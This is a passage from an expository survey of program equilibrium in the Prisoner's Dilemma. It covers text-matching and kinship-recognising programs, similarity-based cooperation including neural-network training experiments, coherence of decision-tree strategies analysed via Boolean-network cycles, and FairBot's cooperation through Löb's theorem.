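A program that only searches for PLAY in the opponent's text would cooperate with this one and get 0. Howard's version checks which subroutine the opponent uses when it faces the game, but no computer can determine that for every possible program. The organisers could instead collect the subroutines separately and run nothing else. That would make the test safe, but only because the subroutine is now the whole program, and an extra space inside it again causes defection.

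A program can also look for a text other than its own. Howard's programs P and Q recognise each other but not themselves. One way to build them is to put a different first word, LEFT or RIGHT, in front of the same two-part text of instructions and quotation. The instructions are to check that the opponent's first word is the other one and that the rest of its text is the same. The resulting payoffs are:

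| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Q** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

P and Q are in equilibrium because a player who replaces either program gets at most 1. In a population where a share p of players use P and the rest use Q, a P player expects 3 − 2p and a Q player expects 1 + 2p. The rarer program earns more, so the population would settle at half of each, with an expected payoff of 2. If the population instead has two rival text matchers, the more common one earns more and takes over. Howard offered P and Q as a model of symbiosis, in which unrelated organisms cooperate, but could not say whether anything in nature works this way.

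P and Q are safe because they check the opponent's whole text. If they checked only the first word, anyone could write RIGHT at the top of a defecting program and exploit P. This is Howard's warning about the green-beard effect, that a label protects its carriers only if nobody can copy it without also behaving as they do. A copy of PLAY is also an unreliable label, because a program can contain it without using it.

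Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, analyse a game in which a player's label is completely separate from its conduct. Each player chooses a tag from 1 to 100 and a rule for responding to the opponent's tag. In every Nash equilibrium both players always defect, because a player can keep the same tag and switch to defection without the opponent noticing. Evolving populations can still maintain some cooperation, because a tag whose carriers happen to cooperate becomes common, and by the time defectors with the same tag displace the cooperators, another cooperative tag may have appeared.

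Howard doubted that real green beards exist. Biologists have since proposed candidates in red fire ants, social amoebae and yeast, but still dispute how widely the effect occurs in nature. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that what helps a gene spread differs from what benefits a player. If one carrier can give up 1 unit of food to provide another with 3, doing so helps the gene spread, even if the second carrier can never return the favour. In the same position, a player who cares only about its own payoff would keep the food.

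Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about labels and other partial information. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing programs on a fixed set of inputs can fail in this way, since a program can behave well on those inputs and defect on others.

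They also simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. More information generally increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that evolved, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew little.

### Recognising kin

Nakayama's kinship-recognising player accepts infinitely many texts and still can't be exploited. It relies on the recursion theorem, which, for any decidable relation between two texts, supplies a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's text has that relation to its own. Decidability alone doesn't make the program safe. For example, "your text is at least as long as mine" is decidable, but DefectBot can satisfy it by adding comments. Nakayama therefore looks for a relation that also guarantees how the opponent will behave.

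The definition of kinship starts from a chosen finite set of dummy instructions, which have no effect on the rest of a program. A program's descendants are the program itself and every text made by adding dummy instructions to its end, in any number and order. Two programs are kin if both descend from the same program.

A computer can check kinship by removing dummy instructions from the end of each text until it reaches one that isn't a dummy. This leaves the program's earliest ancestor, and two programs are kin exactly when these ancestors are identical. Nakayama's proof uses code numbers. Adding instructions never lowers a program's code number, so a search for a common ancestor can stop at the smaller of the two programs' numbers.

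Kinship is an equivalence relation, so it divides programs into separate families. Every program is kin to itself, and if A is kin to B, then B is kin to A. If A is kin to B and B is kin to C, all three have the same earliest ancestor, so A is kin to C.

The player's existence follows in four steps:

1. Let f(x, y) be C if programs x and y are kin, and D if they are not. Since kinship is decidable, a computer can work out f for any two programs.
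2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program x that responds to every text y with f(x, y).
3. Program x therefore cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else.
4. Any kin of x responds to every opponent as x does, because the dummy instructions have no effect. It also has the same kin as x, so it too is a kinship-recognising player.

Step 4 makes the cooperation mutual. With two dummy instructions and at most ten additions, one family contains 2,047 texts. Any two of them get 3 each, whereas text matchers written in 2,047 different ways would all defect against each other.

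An outsider gets at most 1 against a member of the family, so a small group of outsiders can't spread through a population of members. This guarantee holds only if the dummy instructions are also harmless under the rules of the game. Suppose they include an instruction to wait for an hour, and the rules treat any program that takes longer than that as defecting. A player could then submit a member that runs out of time and get 5 against a faster member that cooperates with it.

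### The relative that the family rejects

Nakayama shows that every kinship-recognising player x has a self-sacrificing counterpart z, just as every text matcher does. All of x's kin behave as x does. A program can decide whether a text belongs to x's family, but no program can decide for every text whether it behaves as x does. There must therefore be a program z that behaves like x but is not kin to it.

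Since z behaves like x, it cooperates with every member of x's family. They defect because they find that z is not kin, so z gets 0 and they get 5. A programmer could produce such a program by putting a dummy instruction at the start of x instead of the end, without changing the text that x uses to identify its kin.

One could widen the definition of kinship to also cover dummy instructions at the start, but the same proof shows that the new family has self-sacrificing counterparts too. Nakayama attributes this one-sided altruism to bounded rationality, because it could not exist if players could recognise every program that behaves as they do.

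Kinship-recognising players from different families also defect against each other, although they follow the same rule. A program that cooperated with all of them would have to determine whether its opponent is a kinship-recognising player, and Rice's theorem shows that no program can do this. Nakayama notes that this question is harder than the halting problem. A program can list all the programs that halt, but no program can list all the kinship-recognising players or all the programs that are not kinship-recognising.

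Nakayama sees this as a natural consequence of cooperating with kin, not a limitation, and calls the player a "logically maximal" extension of the text matcher. That seems too strong, since one can always define a wider family, as with the dummy instructions at the start.

### Reducing machines to their smallest version

For some simple machines, such as finite automata, a computer can recognise every variant with the same behaviour. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input one character at a time. Each character moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its final state determines its action. Game theorists have often used finite automata to represent players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

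Suppose automaton A has two states, "even" and "odd", and cooperates with texts that have an even number of characters. Automaton B has four states. It counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again from 0, and it cooperates if it finishes on 0 or 2. To reduce B to its smallest version, a computer does the following:

1. Remove any states that the automaton can never reach. B has none.
2. Group the remaining states by the action they produce. For B, the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}.
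3. Check that each character takes all members of a group to the same group. States 0 and 2 lead to 1 and 3, which are together, and states 1 and 3 lead to 2 and 0, which are also together. If a group fails this check, split it and check again.
4. Merge each group into a single state.

The result is automaton A. The process always ends, because n states can't form more than n groups. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, all automata with the same behaviour reduce to the same smallest automaton, except for the names of the states. Numbering the states in a fixed order removes that difference. Each behaviour then has exactly one description, called its canonical form, and a computer can compare two behaviours by comparing two strings.

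Finite automata are too simple to make this comparison. An automaton that accepts only one text of n characters needs more than n states to keep track of its place in the text. A description that lists all these states is longer than n characters, so the accepted text can't be the automaton's own description. A more powerful program, or the organisers of the game, must make the comparison.

Other restricted languages also have canonical forms. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) sorts small arithmetic programs into classes that compute the same function, and calls a program minimal if no other in its class has fewer operators. The programs `x` and `x + x - x` are in the same class, but only `x` is minimal. Several programs can tie, as `x + 1` and `1 + x` do, so a canonical form also needs a rule for choosing between them, such as alphabetical order.

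One could define a canonical form for general programs in the same way, as the shortest program with a given behaviour, or the alphabetically first if several tie. Every program has such a form, but no computer can always find it. A computer that could would also be able to decide whether any two programs behave identically, by comparing their canonical forms, and no computer can do that for all programs. It can list all the shorter programs, but it can't always tell which of them behave like the original. `Normalise` and Nakayama's stripping of dummy instructions therefore can't give all equivalent programs the same text.

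Suppose the organisers of a game compare two finite automata and give each the signal 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they don't. An automaton's behaviour is then a choice of action for each signal, so only four behaviours are possible. This avoids the circularity of the behaviour matcher, because an automaton responds to the signal rather than to the opponent's text. If both players submit automata that cooperate on 0 and defect on 1, each gets 3. If one player switches to an automaton that behaves differently, the signal becomes 1 and that player gets at most 1. Changes to an automaton that don't alter its behaviour don't affect the payoffs.

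### Measuring how different two policies are

Oesterheld and colleagues study a model that replaces this yes-or-no signal with a number that measures how different the two players' policies are. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based only on that number. A mediator might supply the number, or the policies might estimate it from signs such as a shared code base.

In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂, and that player's policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than the threshold. The number is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the difference is 1/4, so player 1 cooperates with probability 1/4 and player 2 with probability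 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing. Suppose player 1 lowers θ₁ to 0.9. The difference of 0.1 makes player 2 defect 10% of the time. Player 1 defects 20% of the time, because its threshold has fallen by 0.1 and the number it receives has risen by 0.1. The expected payoffs are:

- 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9 for player 1, and
- 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.5 for player 2.

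In this version of the game, a player gets 1 for defecting and 3 if the other player cooperates, and the two amounts are added together. Player 1 loses 0.1 by deviating. If cooperation were worth less than 2 to the recipient, Player 1 would gain from the same deviation.

A small mismatch lowers payoffs only slightly here, whereas two text matchers with slightly different texts get only 1 each. The players still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium. At a shared threshold of 0.4, both cooperate only 40% of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose thresholds of 0 or less and always defect.

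The noise makes this tolerance safe, because even a small move away from the opponent's threshold makes the opponent more likely to defect. Without noise, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both thresholds are exactly 0, which allows no difference. If both were 1, for example, player 1 could switch to 0.4, which would make the difference 0.6. That is above player 1's threshold but below player 2's, so player 1 would defect, player 2 would cooperate, and player 1 would get 4.

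The amount of noise doesn't matter in this example, as long as it has an upper limit. Doubling the noise and both thresholds leaves every probability of cooperation unchanged. If the noise has no upper limit, there is no equilibrium in which both players always cooperate.

### What one number can support

The main theorem is that in every two-player game, a combination of actions, randomised or not, is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. One number can therefore support the same outcomes as access to the opponent's full text, even if that number can only be 0 or 1.

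The proof resembles Tennenholtz's. Each player has a designated policy, which takes the agreed action if the number is at most 1/2 and otherwise carries out the minimax punishment. The measure is 0 if both players submit their designated policies and 1 if either submits anything else.

This measure need not capture similarity in the ordinary sense. For example, it can support an agreement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates two thirds of the time. The measure then treats the two designated policies as identical even though they act differently, and treats two copies of player 1's policy as different. The theorem shows that a suitable number is enough to support such an agreement, but not that a natural measure of similarity will produce that number.

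A second theorem assumes a more natural measure of difference. The measure must treat both players alike and be lowest for exact copies, and players must be able to make themselves look as different as possible while acting however they like. The game must be symmetric, and each action must contribute a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 meet the condition on the game, but the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not, because 5 + 0 does not equal 3 + 1.

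A player could also manipulate the number itself. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can sometimes force it to 0. Suppose a policy that always defects does this with probability q, and that the opponent otherwise recognises the policy and defects. The policy's owner then expects a payoff of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is more than the 3 from honest cooperation if q is above 2/3. Whoever supplies the number therefore has to make it hard to forge, but not impossible.

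### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They used a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating meant imitating one complicated mathematical function and defecting meant imitating another, though a network could also do something in between. Each player got −1 from mutual cooperation and −5 from mutual defection. The difference between two networks was the average distance between their outputs on 50 test inputs, plus noise. The game used the same inputs, except for the number measuring the difference, so a network couldn't behave well on the test inputs and differently on others during play.

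In the first experiment, the researchers started with random networks and trained each in turn to maximise its payoff against the other. None of the 26 runs produced mutually beneficial cooperation, and the average payoff was −5.26. A network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, so neither network could gain by doing it first.

The researchers then pretrained each network against exact copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. When the researchers trained pairs of these networks against each other, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. The two players' payoffs in a run differed by only 0.04 on average.

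The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, but lost some of that cooperation once they trained against each other. Training against random opponents may also prepare them poorly for trained opponents that resemble a cooperator but defect. Another method, which accounts for how the opponent will learn, sometimes produced cooperation without preliminary training, but it was less reliable. With the best of the settings that the researchers tested further, 12 of 20 runs ended in partial cooperation, and only 5 had maintained it over the last 5,000 steps.

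### Responding to the opponent's parameters

Neural networks store what they have learned as numerical parameters, so one might compare those directly. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a related model in which behaviour depends on both players' parameters, but nothing checks whether those parameters match. Each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 1/2 at 0. Player 2 follows the same rule with θ₁ and θ₂ exchanged. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number.

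With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who start near θ = 0 and gradually adjust their numbers to increase their own payoffs move towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7, and towards defection if it is below. Moving towards cooperation doesn't guarantee that it is an equilibrium. Suppose both players have reached θ = 5 and player 1 switches to −5:

| Coupling γ | Player 1 then cooperates | Player 2 then cooperates | Player 1's expected payoff |
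|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18% | 82% | about 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 8% | about 0.3 |

Both players get almost 3 if they stay at 5, so a player gains by switching when γ is 0.7 but not when it is 1.5. Todorov and colleagues confirm that cooperation is an equilibrium when γ is 1.5 by checking every other number a player could choose.

At that coupling, though, the rules themselves produce much of the cooperation. A player who chooses −5 against an opponent at 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the opponent's number affects the player's behaviour more than the player's own number does. Ordinary program games let a player submit DefectBot, but this game has no equivalent. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the coupling as well, the networks reached high payoffs if the coupling started at 1.5, but did not reliably do so if it started at zero.

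## What if a program asks only what the other will do in this game?

A player who wants to say "I'll cooperate if he will" doesn't need to know how the opponent's program would respond to every possible text. One response is enough: the action the opponent takes in this game. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore replace the condition that the two programs are identical with a condition on what the opponent does. Their pseudo-code, which they offer only as a suggestion, is:

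```
IF HisProgram(MyProgram, HisProgram) |= DO(COOPERATE) THEN
  DO(COOPERATE);
ELSE
  DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

The first line tests whether the opponent's program cooperates when it faces this one. The symbol `|=` means "satisfies". The test comes from model checking, a method for checking whether a system with finitely many states has a given property, such as "the alarm eventually stops". A computer represents the system as a graph of states and the steps between them, then checks the property on that graph. This is usually much faster than comparing whole programs.

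Two ordinary programs that ran this test on each other would never finish, so van der Hoek and colleagues use decision trees instead. A computer can check whether a proposed outcome fits the conditions in both trees without running either player's strategy.

### Strategies as decision trees

In this model, a strategy for player i has five parts:

- Sᵢ is a finite set of states.
- Rᵢ is a set of branches that connect the states into a binary tree.
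- sᵢ⁰ is the starting state, at the root of the tree.
- Lᵢ gives each state an action. The action at the root is "null", which means doing nothing.
- Cᵢ gives each branch a condition, called its guard.

When two branches leave the same state, one guard is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has a root and two leaves. The branch to C has a guard Φ, and the branch to D has the guard "not Φ", so a player chooses a strategy by choosing Φ. For two rounds, the tree has four leaves and the player chooses three guards, one for the first round and one for each of the two states that can follow it.

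The basic statement in a guard is do(α), which means that a player performs action α. Guards can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not", and with expressions for time such as "next", "previously" and "eventually". A number in front identifies the player, so (2 : next do(C)) means that player 2 cooperates in the next step. Guards can refer to past, present or future actions, including the player's own.

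Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Written as a tree for player 1, it has the guard "start or (2 : do(C))" on every branch that leads to cooperation, where "start" is true only before the first round.

### Which outcomes are coherent?

An encounter consists of one tree for each player, all of the same depth. A collective outcome consists of one path from root to leaf in each player's tree. It is coherent if every guard on these paths is true. That is, for every player i and every step u before the last, the guard Cᵢ(ωᵢ[u], ωᵢ[u + 1]) is true at step u, where ωᵢ[u] is player i's state at step u.

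For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this comes down to two requirements on the players' actions, a₁ and a₂:

- a₁ is C if Φ₁ is true when the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and D if it is false.
- a₂ is C if Φ₂ is true when the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and D if it is false.

We can find the coherent outcomes by checking all four pairs of actions. The table shows the results when each player's guard depends at most on the other player's action. Each pair lists player 1's action first.

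| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2: always | Player 2: never | Player 2: if and only if 1 does | Player 2: if and only if 1 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Never** | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| **If and only if 2 does** | CC | DD | CC and DD | None |
| **If and only if 2 defects** | DC | CD | None | CD and DC |

If either player's action is unconditional, there is exactly one coherent outcome. If each player cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, much as they were for the two behaviour matchers. If one player copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of its opponent, no outcome is coherent, because their actions would have to be both the same and different.

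A single guard can cause the same trouble if it refers to the player's own action. Suppose player 1 cooperates if and only if player 1 defects. If player 1 cooperates, the guard is false, so player 1 should have defected. If player 1 defects, the guard is true, so player 1 should have cooperated. No outcome is coherent, whatever player 2 submits. If instead each player cooperates if and only if that player cooperates, either action is consistent with the guard, so all four outcomes are coherent.

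A player might try to strengthen the copying rule with the guard "if I cooperate, then you cooperate". When both players use it, mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome by van der Hoek and colleagues' own definition, although they write that mutual defection remains coherent too. In their logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so at mutual defection both guards are true and both players should have cooperated.

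This guard fails against an opponent who always defects, even though it seems to remove the unwanted outcome. If the player cooperates, the guard is false, so the player should defect. If the player defects, the guard is true, so the player should cooperate. The guard depends only on what the players actually do, not on what the opponent would have done if the player had cooperated.

### Different wording, same outcomes

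Suppose player 2 replaces the guard "player 1 cooperates" with "it is not the case that player 1 does not cooperate". The new guard is true in exactly the same outcomes, so the coherent outcomes don't change. This is the main advantage over textual comparison, where any such rewording makes both players defect. Neither player has to recognise that the guards are equivalent, because the definition of coherence uses only whether each guard is true.

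In the one-shot game, a guard is either true or false in each of four outcomes, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 guards that differ in more than wording, and 256 possible pairs. Of these pairs, 108 have exactly one coherent outcome, 81 have none and 67 have more than one. Most pairs therefore don't determine what the players do, although many of them contain guards that nobody would have a reason to submit.

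Van der Hoek and colleagues describe the pair of copying rules as a straightforward encoding of Tennenholtz's program. Like a text matcher, a player who copies the opponent never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome. But two identical text matchers always cooperate, whereas two players who copy each other can either both cooperate or both defect. A text matcher also defects against CooperateBot and gets 5, while a player who copies CooperateBot cooperates and gets 3.

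Are two copying rules in equilibrium? If player 2 copies player 1, every coherent outcome is either CC or DD, so player 1 gets 3 or 1. The answer then depends on what the organisers of the game add to the model:

- If they select mutual cooperation when both players copy, neither player can do better than 3 in any coherent outcome. The rules are in equilibrium as long as a player can't get more than 3 by creating an encounter with no coherent outcome.
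- If they select mutual defection, player 1 gains by switching to unconditional cooperation, which player 2 copies. Player 1 then gets 3 instead of 1, so the two copying rules are not in equilibrium.

### Finding the coherent outcomes

A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is coherent. It works out whether the simplest statements in each guard are true at each step, then uses those results to evaluate the longer statements that contain them. This takes polynomial time, which means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the encounter.

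Deciding whether an encounter has any coherent outcome is much harder. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. NP is like coNP, except that the short, quickly checked evidence is for "yes" answers instead of "no" answers, and here that evidence is a coherent outcome.

The proof turns any logical formula into an encounter that has a coherent outcome exactly when some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. Take the formula "exactly one of x and y is true". The encounter has three players:

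1. Player x either acts or does nothing, with the guard "I act" on the branch for acting. Both choices are consistent with this guard. Acting stands for "x is true".
2. Player y has the same kind of guard, and acting stands for "y is true".
3. Player z does nothing if the formula is false and z acts. Otherwise z acts.

Player z must act in any coherent outcome, because the guard for doing nothing requires z to act. Acting is allowed only if the formula is true. Two of the eight collective outcomes are coherent. In one, only x and z act, and in the other, only y and z act. These match the two ways to make the formula true.

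The match is exact for every formula, so counting an encounter's coherent outcomes is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true. The counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP problem.

These results matter little for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a computer only has to check four outcomes. The proof uses one player for each variable in the formula, plus player z, so a formula with 50 variables produces a game with 51 players and more than 10¹⁵ outcomes. With only two players, a computer can check every pair of paths in time polynomial in the size of the trees. Over ten rounds, each tree has 1,024 leaves, which makes about a million pairs. But the trees double in size with each extra round, so nobody could write one out for a hundred rounds.

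The search can be slow, but it always ends, because the coherent outcomes of any encounter form a finite list that a computer could in principle produce. By contrast, it is undecidable whether two general programs behave identically.

### What circular conditions do

Van der Hoek and colleagues use a graph of which decisions depend on which to predict when an encounter has exactly one coherent outcome. Each point in the graph is one player's decision at one time. An arrow runs from decision A to decision B if a guard for B refers to A, directly or through other decisions. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the encounter has exactly one coherent outcome.

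The proof constructs that outcome. Because no decisions depend on each other in a circle, at least one depends on no other decision, so its guard is already true or false and determines the action. Once all such decisions are settled, some of the rest depend only on settled ones, so their actions are determined too. This repeats until every decision is settled. Each decision allows only one action when it is reached, so the outcome is unique.

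Guards that refer only to past actions always produce exactly one outcome. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. If player 2 starts by defecting instead, player 1 cooperates only in odd rounds and player 2 only in even rounds, because each copies the other's last action. If each player copies what the other does in the same round, there are two coherent outcomes per round, and so 1,024 over ten rounds.

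The theorem doesn't help players cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If there is no circle, at least one player's action is unconditional, and the other player does best by always defecting. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if each player's action depends on the other's, which creates a circle.

Some circles give two outcomes and others give none. Research on Boolean networks, which biologists use to model how genes switch each other on and off, explains the difference. Each switch has a rule that turns it on or off depending on the positions of the switches. A fixed point is a combination of positions that the rules leave unchanged. If we treat cooperation as "on" and defection as "off", the guards of a one-shot game form a Boolean network, and its fixed points are the coherent outcomes.

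Robert proved in 1980 that a network without cycles has exactly one fixed point. *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013) shows how to split this theorem into two parts, one for each of two kinds of cycle. An arrow from one switch to another is negative if turning the first on can turn the second off. A cycle is negative if it has an odd number of negative arrows, and positive otherwise. A network with no negative cycle has at least one fixed point, and a network with no positive cycle has at most one.

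If the whole network is a single cycle, the answer is exact. As Trinh and Benhamou (2024), in *Static Analysis of Logic Programs via Boolean Networks*, explain, a positive cycle has two fixed points, which are opposite in every position, and a negative cycle has none. This accounts for the circular cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Conditions | Negative arrows | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
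| Both copy | 0 | CC and DD |
| Both do the opposite | 2 | CD and DC |
| One copies, the other does the opposite | 1 | None |

This also applies to larger groups. Suppose a hundred players sit in a circle, and each copies the player on the left. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. If one player switches to doing the opposite of what the player on the left does, no outcome is consistent with everyone's rules, even though the other 99 players haven't changed theirs.

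When players depend on more than one other player, positive and negative cycles can overlap, and the outcomes are harder to predict. Van der Hoek and colleagues give an example with voting. If everyone votes yes if and only if a majority does, and the number of voters is odd, the only coherent outcomes are a unanimous yes and a unanimous no. Suppose instead that three of five voters follow this rule, while the other two vote yes if and only if everybody does. Both unanimous votes are still coherent, but so is a vote of three to two for yes. The first three vote yes because a majority does, and the other two vote no because the vote isn't unanimous.

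Coherence has a close counterpart in logic programming, where a program is a set of if-then rules. Van der Hoek and colleagues translate each tree into such rules and show that the coherent outcomes correspond to the program's supported models, in which every true statement follows from a rule whose condition holds. The more widely used answer-set semantics also requires that nothing be true unless it has to be. For two players who copy each other, it yields neither cooperation nor defection unless one adds a rule that each player takes exactly one action at each step. With that rule, the answer sets match the coherent outcomes.

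The acyclicity result also has a precedent in this field. In *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬*, Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025) trace work on acyclic logic programs with a unique model back to Apt and Bezem in 1991. They extend the analysis of cycles to Datalog¬, a language for querying databases, and prove that a Datalog¬ program has at least one stable model (or answer set) if no cycle contains an odd number of negative arrows.

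### Several outcomes or none

Barasz and colleagues object that this approach isn't an algorithm, because many interesting cases have several coherent outcomes or none. A program has to output an action, and when mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, the approach doesn't determine which action to output.

Van der Hoek and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They consider it natural that some conditions fit together in several ways and others in none. They argue that a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none, and that this doesn't make Nash equilibrium an inappropriate concept.

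An encounter with several coherent outcomes resembles an ordinary game with several Nash equilibria, but the two kinds of ambiguity have different consequences. In the ordinary game, we may not know what the players will choose, but any choices they make lead to definite payoffs. In the encounter, the payoffs are still undetermined after the players have submitted their strategies. Without payoffs, we can't say whether a player would gain by submitting something else, so we can't yet look for program equilibria.

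The players' computers also can't each pick a coherent outcome independently. If player 1's computer picks mutual cooperation and player 2's picks mutual defection, player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects, and player 1 gets 0. That outcome isn't coherent, so the guarantee that a copying player never cooperates with a defector doesn't apply. The players need a common rule for choosing, such as "take the coherent outcome with the highest total payoff". This rule would select cooperation between two copying players, but it would leave a tie between CD and DC when each player does the opposite of the other. It also wouldn't help when no outcome is coherent.

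*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the problem by making each commitment respond to the opponent's commitment, not to the resulting action. Two shops that each promise to undercut the other's selling price by $50 can't both keep their promises. But if both advertise a price of $500, and each promises to undercut the other's advertised price by $50, both sell at $450. The advertised prices are fixed before either shop applies its rule, so neither rule depends on the other's result.

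In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and mutual defection is no longer a second possibility. Unlike the copying rule, this approach requires someone to define the types of lawyer, and how each responds to the others, before the game.

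Coherence also does not depend on payoffs. The copying rules have the same two coherent outcomes whether mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player or nothing. Van der Hoek and colleagues intend this, and describe coherence as "prior to" ideas such as Nash equilibrium because it only identifies the outcomes that are consistent with the players' strategies. They suggest that future versions could let strategies refer to the players' preferences.

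The language is also restrictive. A finite tree can describe only a game with a limited number of rounds, and each state in this model offers at most two choices. Van der Hoek and colleagues reply that they chose two-way branching to keep the presentation simple, and that graphs with loops could represent some infinite games. A finite graph still can't represent every strategy. For example, if a player answers each defection with two defections, the number still to be made can grow without limit, and a finite number of states can't record every possible value.

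A more important restriction for the Prisoner's Dilemma is that guards refer only to actions in the current encounter. CooperateBot and a copying player can both cooperate with the same opponent, so a guard that checks only for cooperation treats them alike. But the opponent could get 5 by defecting against CooperateBot, whereas a copying player would defect in return. To tell the two players apart, a program has to work out what its opponent would do in other circumstances. Barasz and colleagues use programs that search for proofs about each other's actions, which also selects cooperation from the two outcomes.

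## Can proving or simulating the other program replace comparing it?

FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues describe, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

```
IF there is a proof that HisProgram(MyProgram) = C THEN
  DO(COOPERATE);
ELSE
  DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs through their code numbers.

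FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. It cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so its owner never gets 0. It can easily find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, but no such proof exists for DefectBot.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is harder to see. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they did for two players who copy each other. Most people expect defection, because each program seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, without end. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and staff expected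 the search for a proof to run out and the programs to defect.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for "Peano Arithmetic proves p", and read the arrow in □p → p as "if the first, then the second". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts □p → p for every statement p. Peano Arithmetic itself can prove □p → p only if it can also prove p. If p is "0 = 1", for example, □p → p means that there is no proof of 0 = 1, so the axioms are consistent. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

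Now take two FairBots, written by different people. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

1. □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
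4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as p.

Peano Arithmetic can carry out all five steps, so there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates. The argument uses only what the programs do when they find a proof, so their texts don't need to match.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain of proofs about proofs by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then p". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p. Then:

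1. If Ψ is provable, Peano Arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable.
2. Ψ and "Ψ is provable" together give p, so p is provable.
3. Since □p → p, it follows that p is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ is provable, then p. But that is Ψ, so we have proved Ψ.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and by step 2, so is p.

For two FairBots, p is the statement that both cooperate. This prediction is self-fulfilling because a proof of p leads both programs to cooperate.

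FairBot tolerates far more variation than the text matcher. Two versions cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything in some shared system to which Löb's theorem applies, and that system can prove that they do. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent and another that assumes it is inconsistent, which cooperate even though their axioms contradict each other.

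### Putting a limit on the search

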